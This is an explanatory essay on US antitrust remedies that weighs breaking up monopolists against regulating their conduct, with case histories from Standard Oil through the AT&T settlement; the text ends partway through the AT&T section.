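# Breaking up large technology firms or regulating their conduct: what the record of US antitrust remedies shows

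## What can be done about a monopolist, and how do the remedies differ?

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, is the main US antitrust provision aimed at a single dominant firm. A judge who finds that a firm has broken Section 2 has two broad options. The judge can change who owns what, usually by ordering the firm to sell or spin off a business, or can leave the firm whole and order it to behave differently. Legislatures face the same choice when they write laws for large technology platforms.

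### What Section 2 forbids

The United States Code's *Monopolizing trade a felony; penalty* (2011) makes it a felony to "monopolize, or attempt to monopolize" any part of interstate or foreign trade. A corporation faces a fine of up to $100 million and an individual up to ten years in prison. But the famous cases, from Standard Oil to Google, have been civil suits in which the government asked for a court order rather than a conviction.

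Congress never defined "monopolize", so the courts had to define it. Since *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court has used a two-part test. The firm must have monopoly power, a lasting ability to profitably charge more than a competitive market would allow. It must also have gained or kept that power by excluding rivals, rather than through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident".

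The Supreme Court held in the Standard Oil case of 1911 that size alone is legal, and Judge Learned Hand repeated the point in the Alcoa case of 1945, writing that a successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins". *Competition And Monopoly*, a Justice Department report on Section 2 that the department withdrew in May 2009 after a change of administration, argues that the hope of monopoly profits helps lead firms to take risks and invent things, so a law against winning would weaken competition. A lawful monopolist may therefore charge whatever the market will bear. In the 1970s Senator Philip Hart sponsored a bill for "no fault" monopolization, which would have removed the need to prove bad conduct, but the Congressional Research Service (2005) notes that such attempts failed.

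Because the offense is the firm's conduct, a judge choosing a remedy has to consider how much of the firm's position came from illegal acts and how much from a good product.

Courts usually take up that problem in a separate stage of large monopolization cases. The court first decides whether the firm broke the law, in the liability phase, and then decides what to do about it, in the remedy phase, often after hearing a second round of witnesses. The Google search case took nearly five years to reach a remedy ruling. The government sued in October 2020, and the liability trial ran from September to November 2023. The court ruled on liability in August 2024, held the remedy hearing in April and May 2025, and ruled on the remedy that September.

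Courts decide liability mostly on past events, but choosing a remedy requires them to predict its effects. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on the search remedies, Judge Amit Mehta compared choosing a remedy to gazing into a crystal ball and added that this was "not exactly a judge's forte". To establish liability, the government need only show that the conduct appears capable of having contributed significantly to the monopoly, but a break-up requires clearer evidence of a causal connection between the two. The government can therefore win outright on liability and still get only some of the remedies it wants.

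### Types of remedy

A structural remedy changes ownership. The usual form is divestiture, the forced sale or spin-off of part of a firm, which most people call a break-up. A horizontal break-up creates competitors in the same business. A vertical break-up separates successive stages of production, such as a network from the services that run over it. The Microsoft case offers an illustration. In 2000 a trial judge ordered the company to split into one firm for operating systems and another for applications, which was a vertical division. A horizontal one would have produced several firms, each selling its own version of Windows. (An appeals court threw out the order, and neither happened.)

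A conduct remedy, which courts also call a "behavioral remedy", leaves the firm's ownership unchanged and sets rules for what it must or must not do. The simplest version, which lawyers call a "sin no more" order, bans the acts that the court found illegal. A broader version adds "fencing-in" terms, which bar related conduct that could produce the same harm, even if that conduct would otherwise be lawful. The most demanding orders impose positive duties, such as connecting rivals to the firm's network, sharing data, or making its products work with rivals' products.

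Compulsory licensing, which belongs to this last group, requires the firm to let others use its patents, code or other intellectual property. According to the Justice Department report, a firm that sets the license price alone can make it so high that no rival will pay, which defeats the order. If a court sets the price, the judge starts to act as a utility regulator. Licensing also blurs the line between the two families of remedy, since a license that gives a rival permanent use of an asset resembles a partial sale.

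Either kind of remedy can follow a trial or come out of a settlement. A consent decree is a settlement that a court enters as an order, so a firm that breaks its terms is disobeying the court. The AT&T break-up of the 1980s came about through a consent decree. In a federal government case, the judge must find that the settlement serves the public interest before entering it.

A structural or conduct decree binds the firm that lost or settled, while a statute binds every firm that fits a definition, whether or not anyone has proved wrongdoing. An agency can fill in the statute's details by rule. Lawmakers can also choose between regulating structure and regulating conduct. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) compares two bills that never became law. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have barred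 certain large platforms from various forms of self-preferencing, which means favoring their own products over those of rivals that depend on the platform. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act would have barred certain platforms from owning some businesses that use the platform. A ban on ownership spares a regulator from judging each practice, but it is a "blunter tool" and more likely to prohibit harmless arrangements.

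A court decree can be tailored to the facts of one case, and it usually expires (the Google search decree lasts six years). But courts have no permanent staff of engineers or industry economists, and the Supreme Court has warned that judges are poorly placed to police complicated orders day to day. An agency is better equipped for that work.

### What a remedy is supposed to achieve

In its 2001 Microsoft decision, the federal appeals court in Washington drew four aims from earlier Supreme Court cases. The remedy should:

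1. free the market from the anticompetitive conduct;
2. end the illegal monopoly;
3. deny the firm the fruits of its violation;
4. leave no practices in place that are likely to lead to monopolization again.

Banning the illegal acts partly frees the market, and fencing-in terms are meant to keep the firm from repeating them. Denying the firm the fruits of its violation is harder, because it can keep an advantage long after the conduct stops. Google's default contracts, for example, brought it search queries that its rivals never saw, and it used the resulting data to improve its search engine. Ending the contracts does not undo that improvement, so Judge Mehta ordered Google to share some of the data with qualified competitors.

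Courts disagree about whether a remedy should always aim to end the monopoly. If a firm won its monopoly lawfully and then broke the law to keep it, the market may already have been a lawful monopoly before the violation, so restoring earlier conditions need not produce new competitors or a smaller market share, according to the Justice Department report. Dismantling a monopoly makes more sense if the firm acquired it illegally. The trial judge who took over the Microsoft case rejected ending the monopoly as an aim there, and Judge Mehta left the general question open in 2025. In the Google advertising case, the government relied heavily on the distinction between acquiring a monopoly and maintaining one. The Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' Post-Trial Brief* (2025) stressed that Google had acquired two monopolies and "not merely maintained" them, and argued that only a sale could end them.

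A court may not use a remedy to punish the firm, to prop up a particular competitor, or to create as much competition as possible.

### Why ownership changes incentives

The main economic argument for vertical separation can be put in numbers. The following example is invented.

Suppose a company owns a network and also sells a service that runs over it. A rival sells a competing service and needs the same network to reach customers. The owner earns a $2 access fee for each customer the rival serves and $5 for each customer its own service wins, so it gains $3 when a customer switches from the rival to its own service. If the owner quietly degrades the rival's access, perhaps by slowing its connections, and 40 customers switch, it gains 40 × $3 = $120.

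Now a court forbids the owner to degrade access. For an owner that cares only about money, the rule works if

chance of being caught × penalty > $120.

If the owner expects to be caught one time in four, the penalty has to exceed $480. A penalty of three times the gain, or $360, deters only if the chance of being caught is better than one in three. The same logic lies behind the triple damages that private plaintiffs can recover in US antitrust cases: the multiple makes up for violations that nobody detects. (The federal antitrust agencies themselves cannot impose civil fines.)

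Some conduct is easier to detect than other conduct. Many Section 2 violations happen in the open, and an exclusive contract leaves a signed document, but a small change to an algorithm is much harder to spot. Justice Department lawyers made this point in the Google advertising case, describing the products as black boxes. They also argued that conduct rules would require Google to act against its own economic incentives. Their argument did not prevail. Judge Leonie Brinkema ordered only conduct remedies, as Montoya (2026) reports in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*.

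Suppose instead that the court makes the network's owner sell its service to an unrelated buyer. The owner now earns $2 per customer from the network, whichever service the customer picks. If degrading one service's connection makes 40 customers switch to the other, the owner gains nothing, and if it makes 5 people give up on both, the owner loses $10. The owner no longer has a financial reason to degrade the connection, so the remedy doesn't depend on anyone detecting it.

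After the sale, the network is still a monopoly, so it can still charge both services a high access fee. The $3 margin has also moved to the service's new owner, who would be willing to pay the network up to $120 to degrade the rival. A vertical break-up may therefore also need conduct rules, such as a ban on favoring one service over another. A side payment at least involves two companies and probably a contract, so it should be easier to detect than a decision inside one firm.

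### What separation can cost

The $120 measures the owner's temptation, not the harm to customers or what they might lose if the firm splits.

Shelanski and Sidak (2001), in *Antitrust Divestiture in Network Industries*, propose a three-step test for weighing a remedy's benefits against its costs. Sidak had been a consultant to Microsoft, and the article is skeptical of the proposals to break it up. The first step compares the gains from lower prices and higher output with any rise in production costs, holding technology fixed. A firm that runs a network and a service together may share staff, equipment and information, and two separate firms would have to pay for some of that twice. The second step adds the effect on innovation. New rivals may invent more, but a split may also break up a research team or leave one of the new firms without one. The third step subtracts the cost of enforcement.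 In their illustration, a remedy with $10 of benefits and $5 of enforcement costs is worse than one with $8 of benefits and $1 of enforcement costs.

A break-up concentrates these costs at the start, when employees, contracts and shared systems must be divided. This is harder in a firm that grew as a single unit than in one built from mergers. A conduct decree is usually less disruptive at first, but monitoring and disputes may continue for as long as it lasts. Delay can weaken both remedies, especially in fast-moving industries, where an excluded rival may be gone by the time relief arrives. A contested sale adds time for planning the division, hearing appeals and finding a buyer.

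McGinnis and Stippich (2024), in *A Remedy-Centered Approach to Antitrust*, warn against what the economist Harold Demsetz called the nirvana approach, which condemns a real market because it falls short of an ideal one. They would even deny liability where no court remedy can reliably improve on the existing market. That conclusion is contentious, but the warning is sound and applies to both critics and supporters of a break-up. Critics should compare it with conduct rules as courts actually enforce them, and supporters should assume it will be messy, as break-ups ordinarily are.

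### How to tell whether a remedy worked

According to the Justice Department report, monopoly power can lead to higher prices, lower output and less innovation than a competitive market would produce. A remedy's success can therefore be measured by its effect on prices, output and innovation, and also by whether new firms enter the market and survive.

None of the four measures is reliable on its own. A price cut may come with worse quality. Output grows when the population does. New firms may enter only because a decree gives them cheap access to another company's assets, and counts of patents or products are a crude guide to innovation. Market share is even harder to interpret. If a remedy is meant to give rivals a fair chance, it could succeed and the monopolist might still keep its customers by offering the best product. But one would also expect a persistent 90% share if the remedy had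 failed.

The bigger problem is working out what would have happened without the remedy. Suppose a service costs $10 before a break-up and $7 five years later. The break-up did not necessarily cause the whole $3 drop. It saved customers $1 if new technology would have lowered the price to $8 anyway, but cost them $1 if the price would have fallen to $6. Nobody can observe the price without the remedy, called the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it, for instance from a similar market that the remedy did not affect. When an order covers a whole country and a firm with no close equivalent, a good comparison may not exist.

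Courts face a related problem, though their counterfactual is the world without the *violation*. In the Google search case, even Google's own economic expert testified that nobody could specify that world precisely. Legal doctrine lets courts resolve some of the doubt against the firm that broke the law, but researchers studying whether a remedy worked can't do the same.

Comparing break-ups with conduct remedies is even harder, because it requires an estimate of how the same firm would have fared under the other kind of order. Comparing different cases is of limited help, because courts have mostly ordered break-ups of firms that built their monopolies through mergers, and those firms are also the easiest to split. A good record for past break-ups could therefore partly reflect which firms the courts chose to split.

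## How often were monopolists broken up before AT&T, and did it restore competition?

US courts have seldom broken up a monopolist, and most of the organizations they did break up were cartels or products of mergers. The most detailed count is in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (Crandall 2001). Robert Crandall, a Brookings Institution economist, had consulted for Microsoft in its antitrust case, and the paper came out while the order to split Microsoft was on appeal. The paper argues against break-ups, but its data are detailed enough for readers to check the argument.

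### Counting the break-ups

Crandall went through more than 4,000 case summaries from 1890 to 1996. He found 423 monopolization cases that the government had won or settled and that he had enough information to classify. Of these, 87 were criminal cases, which all ended in fines. The other 336 were civil cases:

| Remedy | Civil cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct remedy | 172 | 51% |
| Compulsory licensing | 69 | 21% |
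| Divestiture or dissolution | 63 | 19% |
| Limits on lines of business | 32 | 10% |

Crandall groups the last two rows together as 95 "structural" cases. But only the 63 divestitures and dissolutions clearly qualify, because an order that keeps a firm out of a line of business, or makes it sell products it previously only leased, doesn't necessarily change who owns anything.

Of those 63 cases, 43 involved collusion. Many of the defendants were trade associations, such as the Barbers' Supply Dealers' Association and the Greater New York Roll Bakers Association. Another 17 cases involved mergers. Only three concerned a single firm that had not used mergers or collusion to gain a monopoly: IBM (sued in 1952), the Kansas City Star newspaper (1953) and AT&T (1974).

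A firm that grew as one unit is the hardest kind to split. A court can dissolve a price-fixing association without moving its members' factories or staff, and a firm built from recent mergers often still has separate subsidiaries. So even if the other 60 orders had all worked well, they would be weak evidence about breaking up a firm that grew from within.

The categories involve some judgment. Crandall lists Standard Oil under collusion, although it had bought many of its rivals. He lists United Shoe Machinery under mergers in one table but adds it to the single-firm cases in another because, he says, mergers weren't a major source of its position. This is partly why he counts three single-firm break-ups in his text but "four or five" in his summary.

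Break-ups are also rare in other counts, which use different denominators. Kovacic, in *Failed Expectations* (1989), counted 145 government suits against monopolies, including those the government lost, and found substantial divestiture in 34 (23%). Phillips, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), put the share below 20% for suits against single firms, and below 10% without the merger cases, in his skeptical speech *We Need to Talk* (2019).

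### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller and his associates formed Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870. Rivals accused it of extracting special railroad rates, keeping them off its pipelines and cutting prices selectively to drive them out of business. The federal government sued in 1906, and in May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to dissolve the company.

The order required the New Jersey holding company that owned the stock of the Standard companies to distribute it to its own shareholders. This produced 34 independent companies by the usual count (Crandall says 38). Each kept the assets it already had. Standard of California had extensive pipelines and marketing facilities, Standard of Kansas had neither, and South Penn Oil produced crude but had no pipelines to move it. The ten refining companies were far apart and started out with the same owners. Phillips quotes Judge Richard Posner's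 conclusion that the decree "substituted a series of regional monopolies for a national monopoly".

Standard was also losing market share before 1911. The fields of Kansas, Oklahoma, Texas, Louisiana and California produced 7% of US crude oil in 1899 and nearly two-thirds by 1909. Standard was weak there, and competitors such as Gulf Oil and the Texas Company could build their own pipelines. Its share of US refining capacity fell from 82% in 1899 to 64% in 1911. By 1911 its rivals sold nearly 70% of the country's fuel oil and 34% of its gasoline, compared with about 15% of all refined products in 1899.

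Crandall concludes that the decree came too late to matter. As further evidence, he notes that the former Standard companies' combined share kept falling along its earlier trend, to 50% in 1920. But the 1920 figure measures crude oil processed, not capacity, so it isn't quite comparable with the earlier figures. It also adds together companies that no longer had a common parent. If those companies competed with each other, the market was far less concentrated than the 50% suggests. They probably didn't compete much at first, given their separate territories and common shareholders, but their combined share doesn't show whether they did.

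Antitrust law may also have contributed to the earlier decline. A partial list of state suits against Standard includes 20 from 1904 to 1906, and the historian Joseph Pratt has argued that Texas antitrust law kept the company from extending its power to the Gulf fields. Crandall reasonably sets Pratt's theory aside because he is studying federal enforcement, but that leaves open how much of the new competition would have appeared without any antitrust law.

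Raw prices show no obvious benefit from the decree, but they are weak evidence of its effect because Americans were buying cars, refiners could get only so much gasoline out of a barrel of crude, and the First World War increased exports. Gasoline nearly doubled, from 13.4 cents a gallon in 1909 to 26 cents in 1917. Kerosene fell from 9.5 cents to 6 cents by 1911 and then returned to about 9 cents.

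Crandall tried to isolate the break-up's effect with a regression on annual data from 1889 to 1917, controlling for national income, electricity production and time trends. He estimated that the real price of crude was about 50 cents a barrel (in 1958 dollars) higher after the break-up than those factors would predict. The estimate is very imprecise. Its t-statistic of 0.88 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 70 cents lower to $1.70 higher. He also estimated a marginally statistically significant fall in crude output. The data cover only six years after the decree, four of which overlapped with the war.

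The price of crude oil is also the wrong measure of the effect on consumers. Crandall used it because he lacked annual gasoline and kerosene prices for the whole period. But the Standard companies were the main buyers of crude, and splitting a dominant buyer should raise the price that producers receive, as he notes. A higher crude price could therefore mean that the remedy worked.

Several researchers have looked at Standard's share price instead. If investors had expected the break-up to end monopoly profits, the stock should have fallen. Burns (1977), in *The Competitive Effects of Trust-Busting*, found that the stock gained more after the Supreme Court's decision than it had lost when the government announced its suit. He attributed this to the decree's "benign" nature. Crandall repeated the test with monthly data and found that the stock lagged the market by about 8% in total around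 the case's three main events. According to *Titan Agonistes* (2004), the major events produced no statistically significant abnormal returns, and Rockefeller's fortune tripled after the order.

This is decent evidence that investors didn't expect the decree to hurt them much, but weaker evidence that the decree failed. Investors may have seen the ruling coming, or thought Standard had little monopoly power left to lose. They may also have expected the separate companies to be better run.

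Comanor and Scherer (1995), in *Rewriting History*, reached a more favorable view by comparing Standard Oil with U.S. Steel, another giant built from mergers, which the Supreme Court left whole in 1920. They looked at changes in the companies' market shares, productivity and plant sizes, among other things. In a passage that Phillips quotes, they judged that the dissolution had "generally positive consequences" for the oil industry, but that its effects were modest at first because competition didn't intensify immediately. Phillips objects that it is hard to control for everything else that changed in the two industries in such a comparison. He's right that this is a serious problem, since a series of enormous oil discoveries was changing the industry. Still, if the benefits took years to arrive, a regression that stops in 1917 would probably miss them.

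Patenting in oil-related technologies rose by an estimated 14.9% after the break-up of Standard Oil, relative to other technologies in the same patent classes (95% confidence interval 5.3% to 24.6%). The estimate comes from Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, which mainly studies the 1984 break-up of AT&T but applies a similar method to Standard Oil. Patenting in the two groups of technologies followed very similar trends from 1895 to 1912 and started to diverge in 1913.

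The main weakness is how the study identifies oil technologies. Patent records from before 1910 mostly lack the owner's name, so Watzinger and Schnitzer couldn't start from Standard's own patents. Instead, they counted a technology as oil-related if at least one patent in it from 1931 to 1940 had the word "oil" in its title or its owner's name. A technology that boomed after 1911 for any reason would have had more patents by the 1930s, and so more chances to qualify, which could inflate the estimate. The spread of the car could also inflate it. Watzinger and Schnitzer reply that they find a similar increase after the AT&T break-up, 70 years later, which makes a coincidence less likely, though they concede there are too few break-ups to test this. The result makes it hard to argue that the break-up damaged innovation in oil, but it is much less certain that the break-up caused the whole increase.

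Prices and patents also measure only part of what the public wanted. Lamoreaux (2019) argues in *The Problem of Bigness* that Americans have always worried about the political and economic dangers of big firms, not just about high prices. None of the estimates above measures political influence.

### American Tobacco

The Supreme Court decided the American Tobacco case in the same year. The tobacco trust had grown by acquiring rivals and pricing aggressively, allegedly below cost at times. In 1910 it made 86% of US cigarettes and more than 96% of snuff, but only 14% of cigars.

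This break-up took more planning than Standard Oil's because the court had to create new companies out of integrated operations. The plan left American Tobacco with 37% of national cigarette production and gave 28% to Liggett & Myers and 15% to Lorillard. The court approved it in November 1911, and the companies had until February 1912 to carry it out. Critics objected that three firms were too few and that the trust's large shareholders would hold important positions in all of them. The court replied that it was a court of law, not a commerce commission.

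The critics seem to have been right. The new companies competed for market share mostly through advertising. After adjusting for inflation, the price of ordinary cigarettes rose by about 10% between 1910 and 1913, while the more expensive "Turkish" brands became about 6% cheaper. Tobacco farmers didn't benefit noticeably either, since the price they received rose by less than inflation.

The price series is too short to prove much, but the profit figures cover a much longer period. The four major companies, by then including Reynolds, the maker of Camel, earned an average of 17.5% on their tangible net worth from 1912 to 1949, about the same as the trust had earned from 1898 to 1908. An intact trust might have earned even more as cigarette smoking spread, so the break-up may have had some effect, but the figures suggest that it fell well short of creating a competitive market. The government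 later accused the cigarette makers of conspiring to fix prices, in a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1946.

The case shows how much the effect of a break-up can depend on its design. Splitting one seller into three does little to make them compete on price if the three have overlapping owners.

### Alcoa

The aluminum industry eventually gained new competitors without a break-up of its dominant firm, the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa). The government first sued Alcoa in 1912 and obtained a consent decree. Under the decree, Alcoa gave up its interest in a Canadian subsidiary, dropped contracts that may have kept two chemical companies from making aluminum, and agreed not to discriminate against other manufacturers that bought its metal. Neither chemical company entered the business afterward, and in the late 1930s Alcoa still supplied 90% of the country's new aluminum.

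The government sued Alcoa again in 1937. It lost at trial but won on appeal in 1945, when Judge Learned Hand held that the company had monopolized the market. Hand postponed the remedy until after the war because the war had transformed the industry. The government had built its own aluminum plants, which by 1944 made up about half of US smelting capacity. A law passed that year required it to sell surplus plants in a way that promoted competition.

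The board in charge of the sale approached more than 200 companies. Only two, Reynolds and Kaiser, were willing to spend enough to become integrated producers, and they received almost all of the plants between 1946 and 1948. Alcoa also let them use its patents for refining aluminum ore without paying royalties. In 1950 another judge refused to break up Alcoa, partly because it now had rivals. But he made its major shareholders choose between their stock in Alcoa and in its Canadian sister company, so the remedy had a small structural element.

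Alcoa's share fell to 40% by 1955, although its output was more than four times its 1937 level. But Crandall found no statistically detectable shift in the real price of aluminum after 1945 in regressions that controlled for input costs, the price of steel and other factors.

Crandall thinks new firms would probably have entered anyway, because the market had been too small before the war to support several producers and was now large enough. This is plausible but can't be tested, because there is no observed case of entry without government support. Reynolds and Kaiser started with government plants, and the three companies that entered in the 1950s had help from a Korean War program that offered tax advantages and guaranteed purchases.

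Some economists criticized the courts for doing too little. If Hand had ordered a vertical break-up of Alcoa in 1945, smaller and less integrated companies might have been able to compete, and the board might have found more than two buyers. Crandall raises this possibility but says nobody can know whether such an industry would have survived.

The case is therefore indirect evidence about break-ups. The government changed the structure of the market by adding firms, using plants that taxpayers had already paid for, which is an option few courts will ever have.

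### Paramount

The Paramount case is the main vertical break-up in this group. In 1938 the government sued the eight largest film distributors, five of which owned chains of theaters. In the early 1940s the eight collected 95% of all film rentals. A trial court found in 1946 that they had fixed ticket prices, pooled profits and made theaters take films in bundles, a practice called block booking.

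The trial court chose a conduct remedy, banning the illegal practices and telling the distributors to let theaters bid for each film. In 1948 the Supreme Court rejected the bidding system, fearing that it would involve judges too deeply in the industry's daily business, and told the trial court to reconsider a break-up. Two companies agreed to separate their theaters, and the court ordered the other three to do so between 1950 and 1952. Crandall reports that the separation still needed substantial continuing enforcement by the courts as the distributors looked for new ways to get their films shown. The decrees stayed in force until a court ended them in 2020.

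The remedy failed to produce its intended results, which were access to theaters for independent distributors, more films and cheaper tickets. From 1948 to 1967, ticket prices rose by about 66% after inflation, and the major distributors cut their releases from 248 films a year to about 150. The seven majors that survived still took 70% to 72% of rentals in 1966–67, compared with 76% in 1948. Their share of box-office receipts rose from 30% to 46%.

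Television spread at the same time, which makes the effect of the decrees hard to isolate. Theater admissions fell by more than two-thirds from 1948 to 1958, then halved again over the next nine years. New distributors had little reason to enter a shrinking market, even with the decrees in place. Crandall argues that falling demand should have lowered ticket prices, especially if the decrees had just broken up a cartel, so he considers the price increase strong evidence against them.

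Crandall considers two explanations. The economists Arthur DeVany and Ross Eckert argued that the banned practices had been an efficient way to distribute films, in which case the decrees raised costs. Alternatively, the distributors may have kept colluding. They reported receipts from individual theaters to the trade press every week, so each could have spotted a rival that cut its rates. If the first explanation is correct, the government should never have brought the case, but if the second is, the remedy was too weak. The data don't distinguish between them, and Crandall's figures stop in 1967, more than fifty years before the decrees ended.

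### United Shoe Machinery

Courts tried both regulating the United Shoe Machinery Corporation's conduct and breaking it up. In 1949 its share of the major machines in US shoe factories was 91%. It leased many of them on ten-year terms, with a clause that required customers to use each machine to its full capacity. The company enforced the clause when a customer replaced a United machine with a rival's, but waived the penalty when the replacement was another United machine.

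The government sued United Shoe Machinery in 1947 and asked the court to split it into three complete shoe machinery companies. Judge Charles Wyzanski ruled against United in 1953 but refused to split it, because it made all its machines in one plant. He ordered it to offer its machines for sale as well as for lease, on terms that didn't strongly favor leasing. New leases could last no more than five years, and customers could return a machine after one year without a special charge.

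Ten years later, United's share of shoe machinery revenue had fallen from about 85% to 62%, new firms had entered and a secondhand market had developed. Even Crandall grants at least "a modicum of evidence" that the case made the market more competitive, although he finds no sign of lower prices or more innovation.

Crandall and Winston (2003), in *Does Antitrust Policy Improve Consumer Welfare?*, are less impressed, objecting that United's revenue grew by more than twice as much as that of its four main competitors combined. This argument is fairly weak. The company figures in Crandall's earlier paper show that United's revenue grew by about $15.4 million from 1954 to 1963, while the four competitors' grew by about $9.7 million, so United's gain was 1.6 times theirs. More importantly, those figures cover all of United's business. Its revenue from leasing and selling shoe machinery fell from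 about $32 million in 1953 to $24 million in 1963.

Crandall and Winston's evidence on prices is indirect, because shoe machines varied too much for anyone to construct a price index. They compare the value of machinery shipments with the value of shoe shipments. The ratio stayed at 1.2% from 1954 to 1967, and they argue that it would have fallen if machines had become cheaper. They acknowledge that it could also have stayed flat if cheaper machines led factories to buy more of them, but they know of no evidence that this happened.

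The government still wasn't satisfied with the decree. Wyzanski's court left it unchanged after its review, but the Supreme Court told the lower court to consider stronger measures, and in 1969 United had to divest about a third of its remaining shoe machinery business. By then imported shoes had sent the American shoe industry into a steep decline. Neither Crandall nor Crandall and Winston estimate what the divestiture added. The case therefore gives some evidence that a conduct decree can open up a market, but it doesn't really test whether an early break-up would have done better.

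### What the older cases leave unresolved

Crandall and Winston concede that researchers have left useful data unexplored and have rarely applied modern methods to individual antitrust cases. They say existing knowledge isn't good enough to support sweeping policy recommendations. But they advise the authorities to prosecute only the most egregious violations until economists can show which cases help consumers.

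That advice depends on who should bear the burden of proof. Crandall argues that the government should, because litigation and restructuring are expensive and the gains therefore need to be large. This is sensible, but failing to detect a gain doesn't show there was none, particularly when the available tests would miss anything small. Someone who worries more about unchecked monopolies than about unnecessary break-ups could put the burden on the monopolist from the same record.

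The record can't support several popular claims because it lacks counterfactuals. It can't show that the Standard Oil break-up made the oil industry competitive, or that the industry would have become equally competitive without it. It can't show that separating the theaters raised ticket prices, or whether break-ups generally work better or worse than conduct remedies, since none of these studies compares the two remedies for the same firm.

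Studies of individual decrees may also miss the effects of threatening a break-up. Kovacic cites the economist Don Waldman, who concluded that after the government sued, some dominant firms changed their behavior in ways that made it easier for competitors to enter. If so, part of the benefit came before the remedy, and a researcher comparing competition before and after the remedy would attribute that part to the market.

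Delay is much easier to measure. The theater separations came at least 12 years after the government filed suit, and the United Shoe divestiture came 22 years after. Even the Standard Oil case took almost five years to reach a final decision, though the company was already divided into subsidiaries. Technology and demand had changed substantially in most of these industries by the time the remedies took effect.

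### The failed wave of 1969 to 1982

Kovacic divides the government's campaigns against monopolies into three periods. From 1904 to 1920, it usually won and usually obtained structural relief. From 1937 to 1956, it usually established liability but failed to get the restructuring it wanted. From 1969 to 1982, most of its cases collapsed before trial or failed to establish liability.

The third campaign was very ambitious. A task force under President Lyndon Johnson had proposed restructuring large parts of the economy, and the Nixon and Ford administrations continued the effort. The Justice Department sued IBM, AT&T and the two leading tire makers, Goodyear and Firestone. The FTC brought cases against oil refiners and breakfast cereal makers on a new theory of "shared monopoly", under which several large firms could together break the law without an explicit agreement.

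The best-known failure was the suit the Justice Department filed against IBM in January 1969, in the last days of the Johnson administration. The department asked the court to split the company into several independent computer makers. A 1952 suit against IBM had ended in a consent decree, but Crandall and Winston find little evidence that the decree helped competition in computers. IBM had moved from tabulating machines to mainframes and quickly come to dominate those too.

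The new case lasted 13 years. The trial took 700 days and produced more than 104,000 pages of transcript. By late 1978 the two sides had handed over about 91 million pages of documents and questioned more than 1,300 witnesses under oath before trial. The Justice Department spent almost $17 million, not counting expert witnesses, and Kovacic thinks IBM surely spent several times as much. Robert Bork, a prominent critic of antitrust enforcement, called the suit "the Antitrust Division's Vietnam". When the department dropped the case in 1982, IBM no longer sold any product it had offered in 1969, according to Crandall, and was struggling to compete with Apple in personal computers.

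The FTC's oil case went even worse. After eight years it hadn't reached trial, and both sides agreed that exchanging evidence would take at least several more. One defense lawyer estimated the total cost to everyone involved at nearly $100 million.

We can't tell from these failures whether breaking up IBM or the oil companies would have worked, because no court ordered a break-up. The government would also have had to win its case before a court could impose a conduct remedy. But supporters of break-ups have to count the cost of the suits that fail as well as the results of the few that succeed. In IBM's case, rival products had also begun to restore some competition before the court could reach a decision.

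The campaign did have a few successes. The FTC obtained a divestiture from the fruit cooperative Sunkist and made Xerox license its copier patents. The largest came in January 1982, when the Justice Department dropped its case against IBM and, on the same day, announced that AT&T had agreed to a break-up.

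## What did the break-up of AT&T achieve?

The break-up of AT&T is the strongest evidence for structural remedies. After it took effect in 1984, competition in long-distance calling grew quickly and patenting in telecommunications increased. But the decree that broke up the company also imposed extensive conduct rules, and economists still disagree about which part of it caused these changes.

### The Bell System and its bottleneck

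AT&T was the parent of a group of companies known as the Bell System. According to Watzinger and Schnitzer, its local operating companies provided more than 85% of US local telephone service, and its Long Lines division had about 85% of the long-distance market. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, had 82% of the market for telephone equipment, and Bell Laboratories did the group's research. In 1974 the Bell System employed about a million people and had revenue equal to 1.7% of US GDP, compared with 1.3% for Apple in 2020.

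The local lines were a bottleneck, a facility that one firm controlled and that its rivals needed to reach customers. A long-distance call starts and ends on local lines, so a rival carrier had little to sell unless AT&T's local companies connected it at both ends. Rival equipment makers couldn't sell telephones that customers weren't allowed to plug in. The local companies also bought most of their equipment from Western Electric.

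State regulators limited what the local companies could charge, which gave AT&T a reason to seek extra profit in long-distance service and equipment, where regulation was looser. Watzinger and Schnitzer call this incentive debatable because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was supposed to stop AT&T from acting on it.

### Why regulation had not solved the problem

Congress created the FCC in 1934 to regulate interstate communications, while state commissions regulated local calls. For decades, telephone companies' terms of service barred customers from attaching their own equipment. In its 1968 Carterfone decision, the FCC struck down AT&T's ban on phones that Western Electric hadn't made, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. But the commission didn't try to open all customer equipment to competition until the mid-1970s, and state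 regulators fought that policy in court until 1976.

Long-distance service was harder to open to competition, partly because regulators, as Crandall explains, kept its prices far above cost and used the surplus to hold down local bills. In 1969 the FCC let a small company called MCI offer private lines between St. Louis and Chicago, which businesses could rent for a flat monthly fee, but it did not open ordinary long-distance calls to competition. MCI started selling ordinary calls anyway in 1974, and when the FCC tried to stop it, the federal courts sided with MCI.

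The FCC then had to supervise connections for a competitor it had tried to keep out. AT&T's switches weren't designed to give rivals equal connections, and AT&T often refused to connect them or delayed them through regulatory proceedings. Ten years after MCI's entry, AT&T still had 90% of long-distance carriers' revenue.

### How the settlement came about

The Justice Department sued AT&T in November 1974, alleging that it had kept rival long-distance carriers off its local networks, refused to connect other companies' equipment, and steered its local companies' purchases to Western Electric. The case barely moved until Judge Harold Greene took it over in 1978, and the trial began in 1981.

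By then the Defense Department and the Reagan administration were continually pressing William Baxter, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, to settle. Baxter, a Stanford law professor, vowed to litigate "to the eyeballs". He believed that a regulated monopolist, unlike an unregulated firm, has an incentive to monopolize neighboring markets, so he wanted to separate AT&T's regulated business from the rest.

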